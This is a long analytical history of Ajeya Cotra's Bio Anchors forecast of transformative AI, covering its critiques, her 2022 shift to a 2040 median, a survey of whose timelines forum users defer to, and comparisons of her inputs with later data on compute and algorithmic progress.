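Cotra's anchors differed by seventeen orders of magnitude in the computation they required, yet four of the six gave dates within twenty years of 2050, which worried Alexander. When he changed several of her settings, including lowering the budget ceiling to a tenth of its original level, the median moved only to about 2065. The dates are stable because the gap between required and affordable computation shrinks quickly. In the calculation for the medium horizon anchor, it shrinks about ninetyfold every five years until methods can improve no further, so an error of a factor of a thousand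 in the requirement moves the date by less than eight years. The agreement between the anchors is therefore neither strong evidence for 2050 nor a sign that Cotra steered her inputs toward it.

Among the objections, Alexander found Yudkowsky's doubts about biological anchors and argument about new paradigms most persuasive. In the report's favor, he gave weight to Shulman's argument that new methods follow computing power, and to Christiano's table comparing human inventions with their natural counterparts. The natural versions were usually better by a few powers of ten, which made the step from brains to machines seem less mysterious to Alexander.

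He updated only slightly on the report. He had already averaged surveys and public forecasts to get a date around 2050, which was close to Cotra's. He did not know how to move toward Yudkowsky's date because Yudkowsky would not give one. He also thought the choice had little practical importance, because anyone with a promising safety project could get money for it whether transformative AI was five years away or thirty. That may have been true for projects seeking grants in early 2022, but the date mattered more to a foundation deciding how quickly to spend its endowment.

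### Data as the missing constraint

A commenter on Karnofsky's reply who knew natural language processing, the branch of AI concerned with text and speech, made a more practical criticism of the model. GPT-3 could learn by predicting the next word in the vast amount of text on the internet, which the commenter thought was a lucky case. If that approach stopped working, developers would need other data or training environments, and nobody knew what data could teach a machine to do science or run a company.

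Another reader answered that money can buy data. A company that spends $10 billion on computation for a single training run could spend another $1 billion to pay 2,000 trained professionals $100,000 a year each for five years to build environments and collect examples. The commenter replied that people think data is easy to buy because they remember the kinds that someone has already bought, such as translated sentences and captioned videos. The commenter had the impression that many young researchers in the field considered poor tests and data a bigger problem than computation, and that LessWrong's readers gave computation more importance than other people did.

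This objection does not depend on a future revolution in AI or on any view about biology. It also weakens Karnofsky's bound, because developers in 2060 might have all the computers they need and still lack training data. He and Cotra had both acknowledged that data could cause delays, but neither had estimated how long. The draft was released quietly, so Cotra probably heard less from people with this kind of experience than such an important forecast deserved.

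### The report's use after the critique

Most readers did not reject the report. Alexander observed that the comments on Yudkowsky's essay were largely negative, even though Yudkowsky had founded the forum where they appeared. Nearly a year later, Hobbhahn was still revising the report's inputs rather than replacing the report.

Karnofsky kept using the report to argue that TAI was likely this century. *Replies to Ancient Tweets* (Karnofsky) records that he told the economist Tyler Cowen in an email that all the ways of running the analysis pointed to "transformative AI this century". Barnett publicly criticised the email in March 2022. Karnofsky's defence supports this use of the report best, but Yudkowsky's critique probably did not lead him to it, because he had described the report as a bound before he replied to Yudkowsky.

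The clearest effect of Yudkowsky's critique was that Karnofsky, the head of Open Philanthropy, publicly acknowledged what the report could not do. After December 2021, people with short timelines could cite him when told to move their estimates toward 2050. Yudkowsky wrote that reading the report had not changed his own estimate at all. In 2025 he returned to the report, alleging that Open Philanthropy's money had influenced what people believed.

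## The author's move to shorter timelines in 2022

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra moved her median for TAI from about 2050 to about 2040. She posted the update in August, before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November and eight months after Yudkowsky's critique. She described it as a record of gradual changes in her thinking and expected the numbers to keep moving.

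| | 2020 | August 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of TAI by 2030 | 8% | 15% |
| Probability by 2036 | 15% | 35% |
| Probability by 2050 | 50% | 60% |
| Median | 2050 | 2040 |
| Year when the probability reaches 10% | 2032 | 2026 |
| Year when it reaches 60% | 2064 | 2050 |

The 8 per cent comes from her 2020 spreadsheet, and the other figures are the rough ones she gave in 2022.

Cotra measured the change in odds. Her probability of TAI by 2036 rose from 15 per cent, or odds of about 0.18 to 1, to 35 per cent, or about 0.54 to 1, so the odds roughly tripled. She therefore thought that what she had seen and worked out since 2020 was three times as likely if TAI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't. For 2050 the same calculation gives a factor of only 1.5, so she had changed her mind mainly about the next fifteen years.

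### Which inputs moved

Cotra listed her reasons roughly in order of importance, beginning with a lower bar for TAI. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought automating most of the work of machine learning research and engineering would be enough, because the resulting systems would soon build others that could do the rest. For example, if human researchers needed ten more years to develop an AI scientist, but suddenly got AI systems that made the field ten times faster, they would need only one year.

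This allows a smaller network and a shorter horizon in the formula. Part of the ten-year shift therefore comes from a change in how Cotra pictured the event she was forecasting, rather than from faster progress toward the event she first had in mind.

A commenter objected that AI research depends on computing power as well as on people, and that the best results usually come from very large training runs. In Cotra's example, if half of the ten years were spent waiting for experiments to run, and AI developers sped up only the other half, the work would still take five and a half years.

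Cotra also put more weight on short horizons. Her main reason for expecting long horizons had been meta-learning, in which a network practises learning difficult skills from scratch. She had seen little evidence since 2020 that this could be done with little computation. Some people cited EfficientZero as evidence, a program that learned how a video game works from a couple of hours of play, but she thought a person would grasp the same facts in 15 to 60 seconds. She would have been more impressed by a system that trained on several games and then learned to play a new one decently in a few hours.

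She no longer thought that the first TAI would need this ability. Models that write code could speed up AI research while staying close to the kind of work they had trained on. There is plenty of code to train on, and a program contains much of the reasoning that went into it, whereas a biology paper leaves out much of the thinking and experimenting behind the result. Another commenter accepted that such models could find many small improvements to existing methods but doubted that these would add up to a new learning algorithm, which automating the rest of science might require.

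Cotra then gave significant weight to a new anchor, a language model scaled up to roughly the size of the brain. Her short horizon range had a median of 32 seconds, while a language model gets feedback about once a second, so cutting the horizon to one second divides the compute requirement by 32. That moves the short horizon anchor's date from about 2036 to about 2032 in the simple calculation used earlier for the medium horizon, provided the floor on how far better methods can reduce the requirement falls by the same factor. A similar addition had already brought the median in Guille Costa's version to 2040.

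Cotra admitted that she had projected prices, spending and algorithmic progress using simple trend lines "which I didn't put very much thought into". She now preferred a model in which progress depends on how much people invest in research. If AI products made money, investment would rise above its past trend, and AI systems might do some of the research. Both would make hardware and algorithms improve faster than she had projected.

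She also corrected an error in her 2020 figure of 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, which was too low by a factor of a little over nine (2.5 × 2.5 × 1.5). This correction comes last on her list, but it moves the date from 2045 to 2041 in the simple calculation for the medium horizon anchor.

None of these changes directly increased Cotra's estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress. One commenter, who had heard that newer data suggested efficiency was doubling every year, asked whether she still expected it to take two and a half years. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* later attributed most of the forecast's error to this estimate, so Cotra had moved her date in the right direction largely without changing the input that most needed correcting.

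### Reflection, conversation and events

Cotra attributed most of the update to "thinking about things more and talking about them with people" rather than to "events in the world". Her list supports this, since the lower bar, the shorter horizon, the language model anchor and the new treatment of investment were all available to her in 2020.

Two of Cotra's reasons came from developments since 2020. Deep learning had kept improving with scale when it could have stalled, which made her modestly more confident in the model's premise. In 2020 she had given that premise an 80 per cent chance, the combined weight of every anchor except evolution. Progress on some benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems, had also been faster than forecasters predicted. She didn't know how much to make of this, because a model built on brain sizes had given her little basis for predicting what AI would do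 in the next year or two. She compared the problem to predicting how well mice would code if people had bred them for it over millennia. A commenter pointed out that the surprise came mostly from two tests, one of mathematics and one of general knowledge, where researchers had combined fairly simple methods with a lot of computation.

Cotra thanked people separately for each reason, which makes the conversations easier to trace than usual. She credited Carl Shulman and Paul Christiano for help with the lower bar, Shulman and Kokotajlo with the shorter horizon, and Shulman and Tom Davidson with the effects of investment. Feedback had also changed her estimates before the report came out. In 2021 she said that readers of an early draft, including some with fairly long timelines, had thought she gave short and medium horizons too little weight, and that she had raised those weights in response.

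Cotra could say which input each argument changed and why, so she was not simply deferring to Kokotajlo when she took up an argument of his. She also still rejected some claims made by people with short timelines. She did not expect a sudden jump in ability from discovering some core of intelligence. She gave only about a 15 per cent chance that training TAI would cost less than $10 billion, and a similar chance that a company worth less than 2 per cent of the largest technology firms would train it.

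She was less sure that she had weighed the arguments evenly. For two years people had constantly told her that her timelines were too long and almost never that they were too short, although most economists and machine learning researchers would probably have called them too short. She was less curious about their objections than she thought she should be, and she spent far more time imagining fast progress than slow progress. Short timelines also made her career choice look better. But she also had a reason to update too little, because a large change would make her earlier judgement look worse. Critics later cited the update as a sign of social pressure on the original forecast, but she described pressures in both directions.

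### Chinchilla and other reasons for later dates

Cotra thought the considerations in favour of longer timelines were much weaker. One was the slow commercial use of language models. She had expected assistants that could write emails and do simple shopping, and coding tools that excited people more than OpenAI's Codex did. Either the models were less impressive than they had seemed, or it was harder than she had believed to turn a capable model into a product people would pay for. A commenter suggested instead that large companies feared that a public model might embarrass them. ChatGPT's success a few months later supports the commenter's explanation.

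The other consideration was the amount of training data. Cotra had assumed that the data needed to train a network with N parameters grows as N^0.8. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues trained a language model called Chinchilla and found that developers should increase data in direct proportion to N to get the best result from a fixed amount of computation. One commenter put the best ratio at about 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each parameter. At that ratio, a network of Cotra's central size, 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, needs about 14 times as much data as her formula gives. That increase alone would more than cancel her correction to the price of computation.

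Several readers thought Cotra was wrong to conclude that the discovery of a more efficient way to train models meant TAI would take more compute, since developers could still train models the old way. Cotra took the size of the network from the brain and then asked how much data it would need, so finding that it needed more data raised her estimate of the compute required. If she had started from a level of performance and looked for the way to reach it with the least compute, the same discovery would have lowered her estimate.

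The readers' approach seems closer to what a developer would do, since nobody has to build a network as large as the brain. One of them added that an animal can't easily get twice as much experience, because it would have to live twice as long. Evolution may therefore have made brains larger than they would need to be if data were easier to get, and a smaller network trained on more data might match them. Others disagreed, arguing either that a larger network learns faster from the same data or that evolution itself supplied a vast amount of training.

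Chinchilla also made the supply of data look like a more serious limit. One commenter cited an estimate of 3.2 trillion tokens of public text, but read the report as implying that a transformative model would need 22 trillion data points. The central values in Cotra's formula give a much larger requirement, about 650 trillion. Another reader expected the shortage to ease within a few years, since researchers had only just begun to focus on using less data.

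### The shape of the forecast and the effect of regulation

Some commenters checked whether Cotra's new probabilities were consistent with one another. Her cumulative probability of TAI rises by little more than one percentage point a year between 2026 and 2030, by more than three points a year from then until 2040, and by one point a year in the 2040s. If TAI had not arrived by 2040, her numbers would imply only a 20 per cent chance of it arriving in the following ten years.

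Cotra defended the slowdown after 2040. She argued that spending on training was growing quickly from a low base and could not keep doing so for decades, so each later year would add less computation than the years of rapid growth had. A reader agreed about the spending but replied that nobody could know it would slow right around 2040, and that allowing for this uncertainty would smooth the curve. Cotra conceded that 10 per cent by 2026 now looked a bit high, and said she was tempted to move it to 2027 or 2028.

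One commenter doubted that voters and officials would let TAI take many decisions away from humans, given how tightly they had restricted nuclear power and human cloning. The commenter added that regulation would be easier if computing power was the main constraint on AI, because chip factories cost billions of dollars and are hard to hide. Another reader thought people would not react until it was too late and that the issue would become a partisan fight.

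Cotra said in 2020 that she was not modelling outside events that might halt research. That is a fair way to limit a forecast, but the commenter argued that a twenty-year delay would matter more than most of the inputs she did model. Such a delay would be twice as large as her 2022 update.

### Who took up the new date

A reader shared the update on the Effective Altruism Forum as a change from 2050 to 2040, and another asked for the word "median" in the title, in case anyone thought they were safe until 2040. In November 2022, Hobbhahn used the 2020 inputs as the baseline for his own version of the model but also discussed the new timelines.

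The 2020 draft remained the usual source to cite. The FTX Future Fund linked to it in September 2022, a month after Cotra had shortened her timelines. The introduction to *AI Timelines*, a 2023 written dialogue between Cotra, Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, used the draft to illustrate the compute-based model that Cotra and Kokotajlo shared. This was reasonable, because the framework remained useful after Cotra had revised its forecast. But the participants were forecasting when AI could replace 99 per cent of fully remote jobs, which is closer to what Cotra had pictured in 2020 than to the lower bar she adopted in 2022. A reader comparing her 2022 and 2023 dates would have had to allow for that difference.

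Other forecasters were also moving toward shorter timelines. In *Updating my AI timelines*, one forecaster gave several reasons for expecting AI sooner, including larger training budgets and the chance that AI would speed up its own development. Another reason was that almost everyone else was updating toward shorter timelines, apart from people who already expected AI within 5 to 15 years and a few holdouts such as the economist Robin Hanson. The forecaster allowed for a bandwagon effect but still updated substantially on this basis, openly deferring to the field as a whole rather than to Cotra.

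Cotra doubted that the new date would change much in practice. In theory, it meant that Open Philanthropy should shift money toward AI from causes such as biological risk. But the foundation already wanted to spend more on AI than it could, because it lacked people to find and assess grants. The effect she expected was smaller than the one on the foundation's priorities that she had described to Kokotajlo in 2021. She expected to be more forceful when recruiting people to work on AI safety. She was also thinking about how much limited AI systems might contribute to safety research in the months before more dangerous ones arrived.

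### Later estimates

By late 2025 Cotra had shortened her timelines again. She said they were about a year longer than those of Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, at the 25th percentile and one or two years longer at the median. A reader worked out that this meant a 25 per cent chance by 2028 and a 50 per cent chance by 2031 or 2032. These probabilities were roughly five times those of the 2020 model, which had given about 5 per cent by 2028 and 9 to 11 per cent by 2031 or 2032.

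The comparison is not exact. The newer estimate was for a weaker milestone than TAI, apparently the point at which AI makes AI research ten times faster, which makes the change look larger than it was. But the 2020 model estimated when training TAI would become affordable, which could be before anyone trained it. Its probabilities for TAI itself would have been lower, which has the opposite effect. A participant in the discussion thought the gap between the two milestones added about two years to the median. If Cotra agreed, her median for TAI would have been around 2033 or 2034, close to the date Kokotajlo had given when he questioned her in early 2021. In February 2026, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* still gave 2040 as her revised date, adding only that her timelines had probably shortened since.

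## A survey of whose timelines people adopted, October 2022

By the autumn of 2022, it was fashionable among effective altruists to ask people for their AI timelines, and most had an answer. Sam Clarke, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, suspected that few had worked it out for themselves. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (2022), he argued that people were probably treating one another's timelines as independent impressions, when everything they knew about the subject came from "the same (e.g.) ten people".

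Clarke feared that people would be too confident in their dates because they thought they had more evidence than they did. People who mostly talked to one another might also settle on similar dates for no good reason. Someone who never explained how they were deferring to others would have no chance to notice that they were doing it badly.

He asked people who give a date, such as "median 2040", to also say where it came from, and gave three examples of a clear answer. In the first, the speaker has thought for half an hour and put their own numbers into Cotra's Bio anchors framework. In the second, the speaker defers to Cotra because she seems to have thought about the question most. In the third, the speaker has no independent view and doesn't know whom to trust. Cotra had moved her own median to 2040 two months earlier.

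Clarke had no figures for how many people deferred, but a commenter on Clarke's post described a case from 2018. More than a dozen people had told the commenter that AI was about to reach a certain ability, and they said they believed it because smart people they trusted did. When the commenter questioned a couple of them further, they said the claim came from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. About a year later, Hassabis turned out to be right. Their trust in him was well placed, but their agreement added little evidence beyond his own claim.

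### What ten forecasts are worth

Suppose ten people each forecast the year TAI will arrive, and each forecast has a standard deviation of 15 years, meaning it typically misses by about that much. If their errors are independent, some forecasts will be too early and others too late, so averaging cancels much of the error. The average then has a standard deviation of 15 divided by the square root of 10, or about 4.7 years.

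If the forecasters share a source, their errors tend to go in the same direction and averaging cancels less:

variance of the average = σ²[1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ]

Here n is the number of forecasts, σ is the standard deviation of each one (so σ² is its variance), and ρ is the correlation between any two people's errors, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. Squaring the sum of the n errors gives n terms in which a person's error is multiplied by itself, each worth σ² on average, and n(n − 1) terms in which it is multiplied by someone else's, each worth ρσ² on average. Dividing the total by n² gives the formula. *Hear Both Sides* (2026), a paper on debates between AI models, derives the same formula and notes that ρ can stand for the average correlation if some pairs' errors are more correlated than others.

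With a correlation of 0.9, ten forecasts have an average error of 14.3 years, hardly better than one person's 15.

| Correlation between errors | Error of the average of ten forecasts | Independent forecasts that would do as well | Error with an unlimited number of forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7 years | 10 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 7.9 years | 3.6 | 6.7 years |
| 0.5 | 11.1 years | 1.8 | 10.6 years |
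| 0.9 | 14.3 years | 1.1 | 14.2 years |

Ordinary deference can produce a correlation as high as 0.9. For example, one forecaster's date might have a standard deviation of 14.2 years. Ten people adopt it, and each moves it earlier or later by about 4.7 years for reasons of their own. Each of their forecasts then has a standard deviation of 15 years, and the correlation between their errors is 0.9. Averaging the ten removes most of the personal adjustments but none of the original forecaster's error.

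Nobody can measure how correlated the errors in people's AI timelines are, because TAI has not arrived. A high correlation would not prove deference either, since people who had each examined the same model would also share its mistakes.

*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed that a group of dependent sources provides only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones, and that the limit on what the group can provide is often remarkably low. *On the uncertainty of a combined forecast* (Magnus and Vasnev, 2023) found that ignoring the correlation can make the stated range around an average far too narrow. In the example with a correlation of 0.9, someone who assumed independence would put the 95 per cent range at about nine years either side of the average, when the correct figure is 28.

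Additional forecasts soon add little new information to an average, even when they come from economists, who can check their forecasts within a year or two. *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)* (2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, found that five to ten representative forecasters provide most of the benefit of averaging.

### Whether people notice a shared source

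Clarke's worry also depends on people failing to correct for the overlap. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, tested this by paying people to guess how many items were in an imaginary container. Four computers produced equally reliable estimates. One group saw all four estimates, while the other saw the first computer's estimate and its average with each of the other three.

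In one round the four estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75. The second group saw the messages 12, 10.5, 11 and 6, from which a careful person can recover the original estimates. Someone who simply averages the messages gets 9.88, because the first computer's estimate has 62.5 per cent of the weight instead of 25.

Participants knew exactly how the computers produced the messages and had to pass a test on it before they began. Most still either corrected for the overlap completely or hardly at all. The mistake almost disappeared when they had only two messages to combine. It also became rare when they saw both arrangements, which drew their attention to the shared source.

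This supports Clarke's advice, because people who know that three friends all started from Cotra's timelines can take that into account. Doing so was harder for the forum's readers than for the participants, because nobody had told the readers who had listened to whom.

### Whom the respondents named

At Kokotajlo's suggestion, Clarke attached a survey to his post and told readers it would take 30 seconds. It was open to anyone and asked respondents whom they deferred to most, second most and third most on AI timelines. Clarke published the results from 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong in *Deference on AI timelines* in March 2023.

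The two most common answers were the respondent's own independent impression and Cotra, each given at least twice as often as any other answer. Kokotajlo, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky came next, each named about twice as often as anyone below them. Respondents therefore named Cotra roughly four times as often as they named anyone outside this group, with the possible exception of Metaculus, which Clarke thought did not quite belong with the rest.

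Clarke also tried a weighted score, giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third. This would have lowered Cotra's position if many respondents had listed her only as a second or third choice. The weighting changed the order slightly but not the overall pattern.

He then grouped people whose views depended on similar assumptions or arguments. One group contained Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and the Bio anchors report, and another contained Yudkowsky and MIRI. In the published analysis code, *AI timelines deference*, mccaffary cited co-written reports and similar public views as grounds for such grouping. Clarke called the first group the Open Philanthropy cluster, but said he did not intend the name as a substantive claim. The cluster's total counts mentions, so a respondent who named Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano added three.

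The leading names had more in common than the grouping suggests. Kokotajlo had a category of his own, but he had reached his date by changing the inputs to Cotra's model. Of the five people respondents named most, only Yudkowsky rejected that model. Many of the respondents' sources assumed that computing power was the best guide to the date, but their dates still differed widely, with Kokotajlo's median around 2030 and Karnofsky's around 2060.

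Clarke had expected less variety in the names and fewer people claiming an independent impression, so the results count somewhat against his idea that ten people supplied everyone's timelines. But he suspected that some of the less popular sources deferred to one of the leading names, which would mean more deference than the answers show. He was also surprised that so few people named Metaculus or the large surveys of AI researchers, but he approved, because many of the researchers had given inconsistent answers and forecasting AGI was not their job.

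### What counted as deference

The survey collected self-reports from 91 volunteers. They had probably read a post about deference just before answering, and Clarke did not think they were representative even of the forums' users, let alone of people who made decisions based on AI timelines. The survey also had no question about who employed or funded them, so it cannot show whether grantees deferred to Cotra more than other people did, a comparison needed to judge the effect of Open Philanthropy's money.

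Claiming an independent impression was also flattering, and Clarke suggested that people with their own views may have been keener to respond because having them is "cool". A commenter, jtm, replied that anonymity would not remove the temptation to claim such a view, since people may not want to admit even to themselves that they lack one, and thought the results might better answer the question "Who do people claim to defer to?" One reader who had filled in the form later suspected that any independent view they had claimed was really a mixture of confusion, strong intuitions and beliefs picked up from people around them. This bias would make the survey understate deference, including deference to Cotra.

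The opposite error was also possible. A respondent who had worked through Cotra's spreadsheet and agreed with it was not deferring in Clarke's sense, but might have written "Cotra", "Bio anchors" or "myself". Clarke agreed with a commenter that the survey could have been clearer, but did not change it while people were answering.

Some commenters on Clarke's post doubted that even better wording could separate deferring to someone from accepting their argument. One argued that people often think they are accepting a technical argument when it is only an excuse to trust the person making it. That person may also leave out the objections. Another pointed out that "deferring" can mean adopting someone's probability outright or only moving toward it. A respondent who moved their median from 2030 to 2031 after reading Cotra could have named her, and so could one who copied her median of 2040.

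The survey also missed people who reacted against a source. One commenter gave the example of Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who argues that deep learning cannot produce AGI. If AI safety researchers dismiss him, his scepticism might lead them to expect AGI sooner, and a survey of deference would not record that influence.

Another commenter proposed a better test, in which a researcher would ask people for their probability of some AI development, show them someone else's, and then ask again. If the researcher varied whether the second figure came from an expert in the field, a professor in another subject or a layperson, the size of the change in people's answers would directly measure their trust in each source. The test could also compare grantees with people who had other sources of income.

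### Reasons to trust the report

The survey did not ask people why they chose a source, but commenters argued about this under the LessWrong copy of *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*. One was surprised that people took the report's predictions so seriously. This commenter wrote that anyone who used its anchors to predict when networks would match human vision or language processing would have overestimated the computation needed by several powers of ten. The commenter had built a simpler model that fitted past progress and now deferred to that.

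Another reader agreed that Cotra's requirements were several powers of ten too high but still called hers the best public model by many measures. The first commenter, who had not looked at the report while building the rival model, then conceded that a proper comparison would require studying it more closely. The report's defender seemed to know its contents better, but a forum exchange between two people is little evidence about the 91 who answered the survey.

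### How Epoch's staff weighed the forecasts

Three months after the survey, *Literature review of TAI timelines* (Jsevillamol, keith_wynroe and Atkinson, 2023) compared ten forecasts, including the report's. It was written for Epoch AI, a group that studies AI trends. Five of the forecasts came from explicit models and five from people's judgement. Eight Epoch staff members weighted each forecast by how much they trusted it, with the weights in each set of five adding up to one.

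| Forecast | Average weight | Range across staff | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Models** | | | |
| Bio anchors report | 0.50 | 0.14–0.83 | 2052 |
| Davidson's estimate, without details of AI | 0.28 | 0.08–0.50 | after 2100 |
| Timing of past economic transitions | 0.16 | 0.04–0.29 | after 2100 |
| Number of discoveries still needed | 0.03 | 0–0.15 | after 3000 |
| Emulation of a whole human brain | 0.03 | 0–0.07 | 2064 |
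| **Judgement** | | | |
| Samotsvety | 0.40 | 0.24–0.55 | 2043 |
| Metaculus | 0.23 | 0.14–0.40 | 2039 |
| Cotra's 2022 update | 0.17 | 0.05–0.47 | 2040 |
| Karnofsky | 0.12 | 0.02–0.25 | 2060 |
| 2022 survey of AI researchers | 0.08 | 0.01–0.18 | 2059 |

Samotsvety is a team of forecasters with strong records on Metaculus and in forecasting contests. Vasco Grilo, commenting on Clarke's results, pointed out that Epoch's staff had given more weight to Samotsvety and Metaculus, and less to Cotra, than the forum users had.

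The two exercises differ in ways that weaken this contrast. Epoch's staff could not choose themselves, and Epoch AI had left out Kokotajlo because he had explained his forecast in less detail. The staff also rated Cotra's model and her personal forecast separately, while a forum user who wrote "Cotra" could have meant either. They trusted her model more than any other but preferred other people's judgement to hers. Readers who had looked at the alternatives might be expected to answer this way, and their answers make it harder to explain the report's standing by trust in its author alone.

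People who gave more weight to the report also tended to give more weight to Cotra's personal forecast. The staff member who gave the report the highest weight, 0.83, also gave her forecast the highest, 0.47. The correlation across all eight people is about 0.6, although with so few people it could easily be chance.

Although the staff worked together on this subject and considered the same five models, they disagreed far more about how much to trust the report than its average weight suggests. Combining the models' probabilities using the weights of the report's strongest supporter gives about a 41 per cent chance of TAI by 2050. Using the weights of the person who trusted it least, who gave it 0.14, the chance is about 16 per cent.

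The forecasts based on judgement agreed much more closely, with three of the five medians falling between 2039 and 2043. But Epoch AI warned that such forecasts may draw on the explicit models, so some of the people behind the Samotsvety and Metaculus figures may have started from Cotra's numbers. One reader of the review suspected a severe echo chamber among the forecasters and preferred methods like Davidson's, which would not be affected by an error in Cotra's figures for the brain.

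## How the forecast's inputs compared with later data

Tom Davidson, Cotra's colleague at Open Philanthropy, built a successor to her model in 2023. In 2025, John Crox compared the growth rates in Davidson's model with data collected by Epoch AI. Davidson kept most of Cotra's framework, so much of the comparison also applies to the Bio anchors report.

### A model in which AI speeds up AI research

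In Cotra's spreadsheet, computers and training methods improve at set rates. Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023) instead makes both depend on research spending, which rises as AI becomes more useful. In this model, AI systems also do part of the research before they can do all of it. Better AI therefore speeds up progress in chips and methods, which leads to better AI.

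Davidson forecast AGI, which he defined as AI that could readily do every cognitive task as well as a human professional. He guessed that training it would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI that could do 20 per cent of those tasks, weighted by their economic value. He expected AI to be speeding up AI research by a factor of at least 1.3, and perhaps 1.8, by the time it could do that 20 per cent.

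Davidson's median was 2043, according to Open Philanthropy, compared with 2053 for Cotra's model, although both used the same distribution for the training requirement. Faster research accounts for part of the difference. He also allowed for larger training budgets, and for the chance that developers could automate work sooner by running AI systems on enormous amounts of computation. Among other versions of his model, *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* has a median of 2045, and Crox started from about 2040.

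Scott Alexander pointed out in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that by February 2026 AI had barely begun to speed up its own development. The feedback Davidson added therefore can't explain why AI already seemed to be advancing faster than Cotra had forecast.

### Spending, prices and computation

Crox published his comparison in *Takeoff speeds update* (2025). The table combines his figures with Alexander's and converts Cotra's doubling times into yearly growth.

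| Growth per year | Cotra, from 2025 | Davidson | Epoch AI's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest training run | 1.3 times | 1.9 times | 2.5 times |
| FLOP per dollar | 1.3 times | very little | 1.35–1.6 times |
| Physical computation | 1.7 times | about 2 times | 3.6–5 times |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3–1.4 times | 1.3 times | 3 times |
| Effective compute | 2.2–2.5 times | 2.5 times | 10.7–12 times |

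Alexander thought that Cotra and Davidson had come close on spending and on the price of computation. Cotra was close on price and on the level of spending in 2025, but not on the growth rate of spending. She assumed a training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and a reply beneath Crox's post cites an Epoch AI estimate of $400 million for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. At her 2020 price of computation, GPT-3 would have cost at most a few million dollars, so she was right to expect budgets to grow at least a hundredfold in five years. But she expected growth to slow after that to about 1.3 times a year, roughly half the rate in Epoch AI's data.

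Alexander also noted that both models ignored the length of training runs. Running the same chips for six months instead of three doubles the computation used in training. This may not be a separate error in Cotra's case, because she forecast the cost of the whole run, which rises with its length.

Alexander wrote that Cotra and Davidson had expected AI to improve by a factor of 3.6 a year, when it had actually improved by a factor of 10.7. The 3.6 appears to be a slip, since it is also his figure for the measured growth in physical computation. Cotra's inputs multiply to about 2.5 at most, as do Davidson's. Going from GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP to a requirement of 10³⁵ FLOP would take about 12 years at a factor of 10.7 a year, 22 years at 3.6 and 30 years at 2.5. Under Cotra's model, it would take somewhat less than 30 years, because she expected faster growth before 2025.

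### How fast training methods improved

Cotra started from one study of image classifiers and lengthened its halving time. The study's original 16 months equals progress of about 1.7 times a year, so her adjustment accounts for less than half of the gap between her estimate and Epoch AI's estimate of 3 times a year. In 2023 Davidson cited a newer Epoch AI analysis that put the halving time for image classifiers at 10 months, and he thought language models were improving even faster, but his model started from roughly 1.3 times a year.

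Alexander's explanation is that researchers had already found the easy improvements for the image task Cotra relied on, while the most advanced AI could still be improved a lot. He cited later research in which the apparent rate of progress differed by a factor of about ten between easy and hard tasks.

Several estimates are close to 3 times a year, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three of them. Epoch AI found that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance had halved about every eight months, or 2.8 times a year. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, guessed about 4 times a year in 2025. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, got about 3 by dividing the fall in the cost of using openly available models by the fall in hardware prices. Their figure is for the cost of running a model, whereas Cotra needed the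 cost of training one, so the match is weaker support than it appears. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which Epoch AI produced with Google DeepMind, put many tests on a single scale and found somewhat faster progress than earlier work had.

All these figures are highly uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a range from severalfold to tenfold or more per year, and reports that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by nearly an order of magnitude. It also suggests that much of the gain may come from better training data. If so, some of the gain may not carry over to TAI, because data that makes a model better at writing code may do little to help it run a laboratory.

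MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a higher estimate still, of 16 to 60 times a year. For each level of ability, it tracks the least training computation any model had used to reach that level, and measures how quickly that minimum fell. This captures progress in matching what earlier models could already do, so it is a poor guide to how fast the requirement falls for something nobody has built, which is what Cotra had to estimate.

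If physical computation grows by a factor of 3.6 a year, effective computation takes 17 years to grow by twelve orders of magnitude at Cotra's faster rate of algorithmic progress. It takes 12 years if algorithms improve by a factor of 3 a year, and 8 years if they improve by a factor of 10. Even the lowest recent estimates of algorithmic progress are much higher than Cotra assumed, but the estimates vary enough to leave the date uncertain by several years.

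### Whether one wrong input explains the error

Alexander concluded that Cotra had been right about almost everything except algorithmic progress. He thought correcting that one input would have brought the forecast very close to the dates people expected in 2026. That result depends on what happens to the floor, Cotra's limit on how far better methods could reduce the requirement, as the simple calculation for the medium horizon anchor shows.

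| Assumptions | Year the median run becomes affordable |
|---|---|
| Cotra's own | 2045 |
| Algorithmic progress of 3 times a year, with her floor | 2045 |
| Algorithmic progress of 3 times a year, without a floor | 2032 |
| The same, with physical computation growing 3.6 times a year from 2025 | 2030 |

Cotra had therefore made two errors about algorithmic progress, one in the rate and one in the floor, and correcting only the rate would not have improved the estimate for this anchor. The last row also requires a training run costing about $200 billion, which is within Cotra's ceiling. Crox thought growth at this pace could continue only until around 2030, after which each leading company would have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres for a single generation of models.

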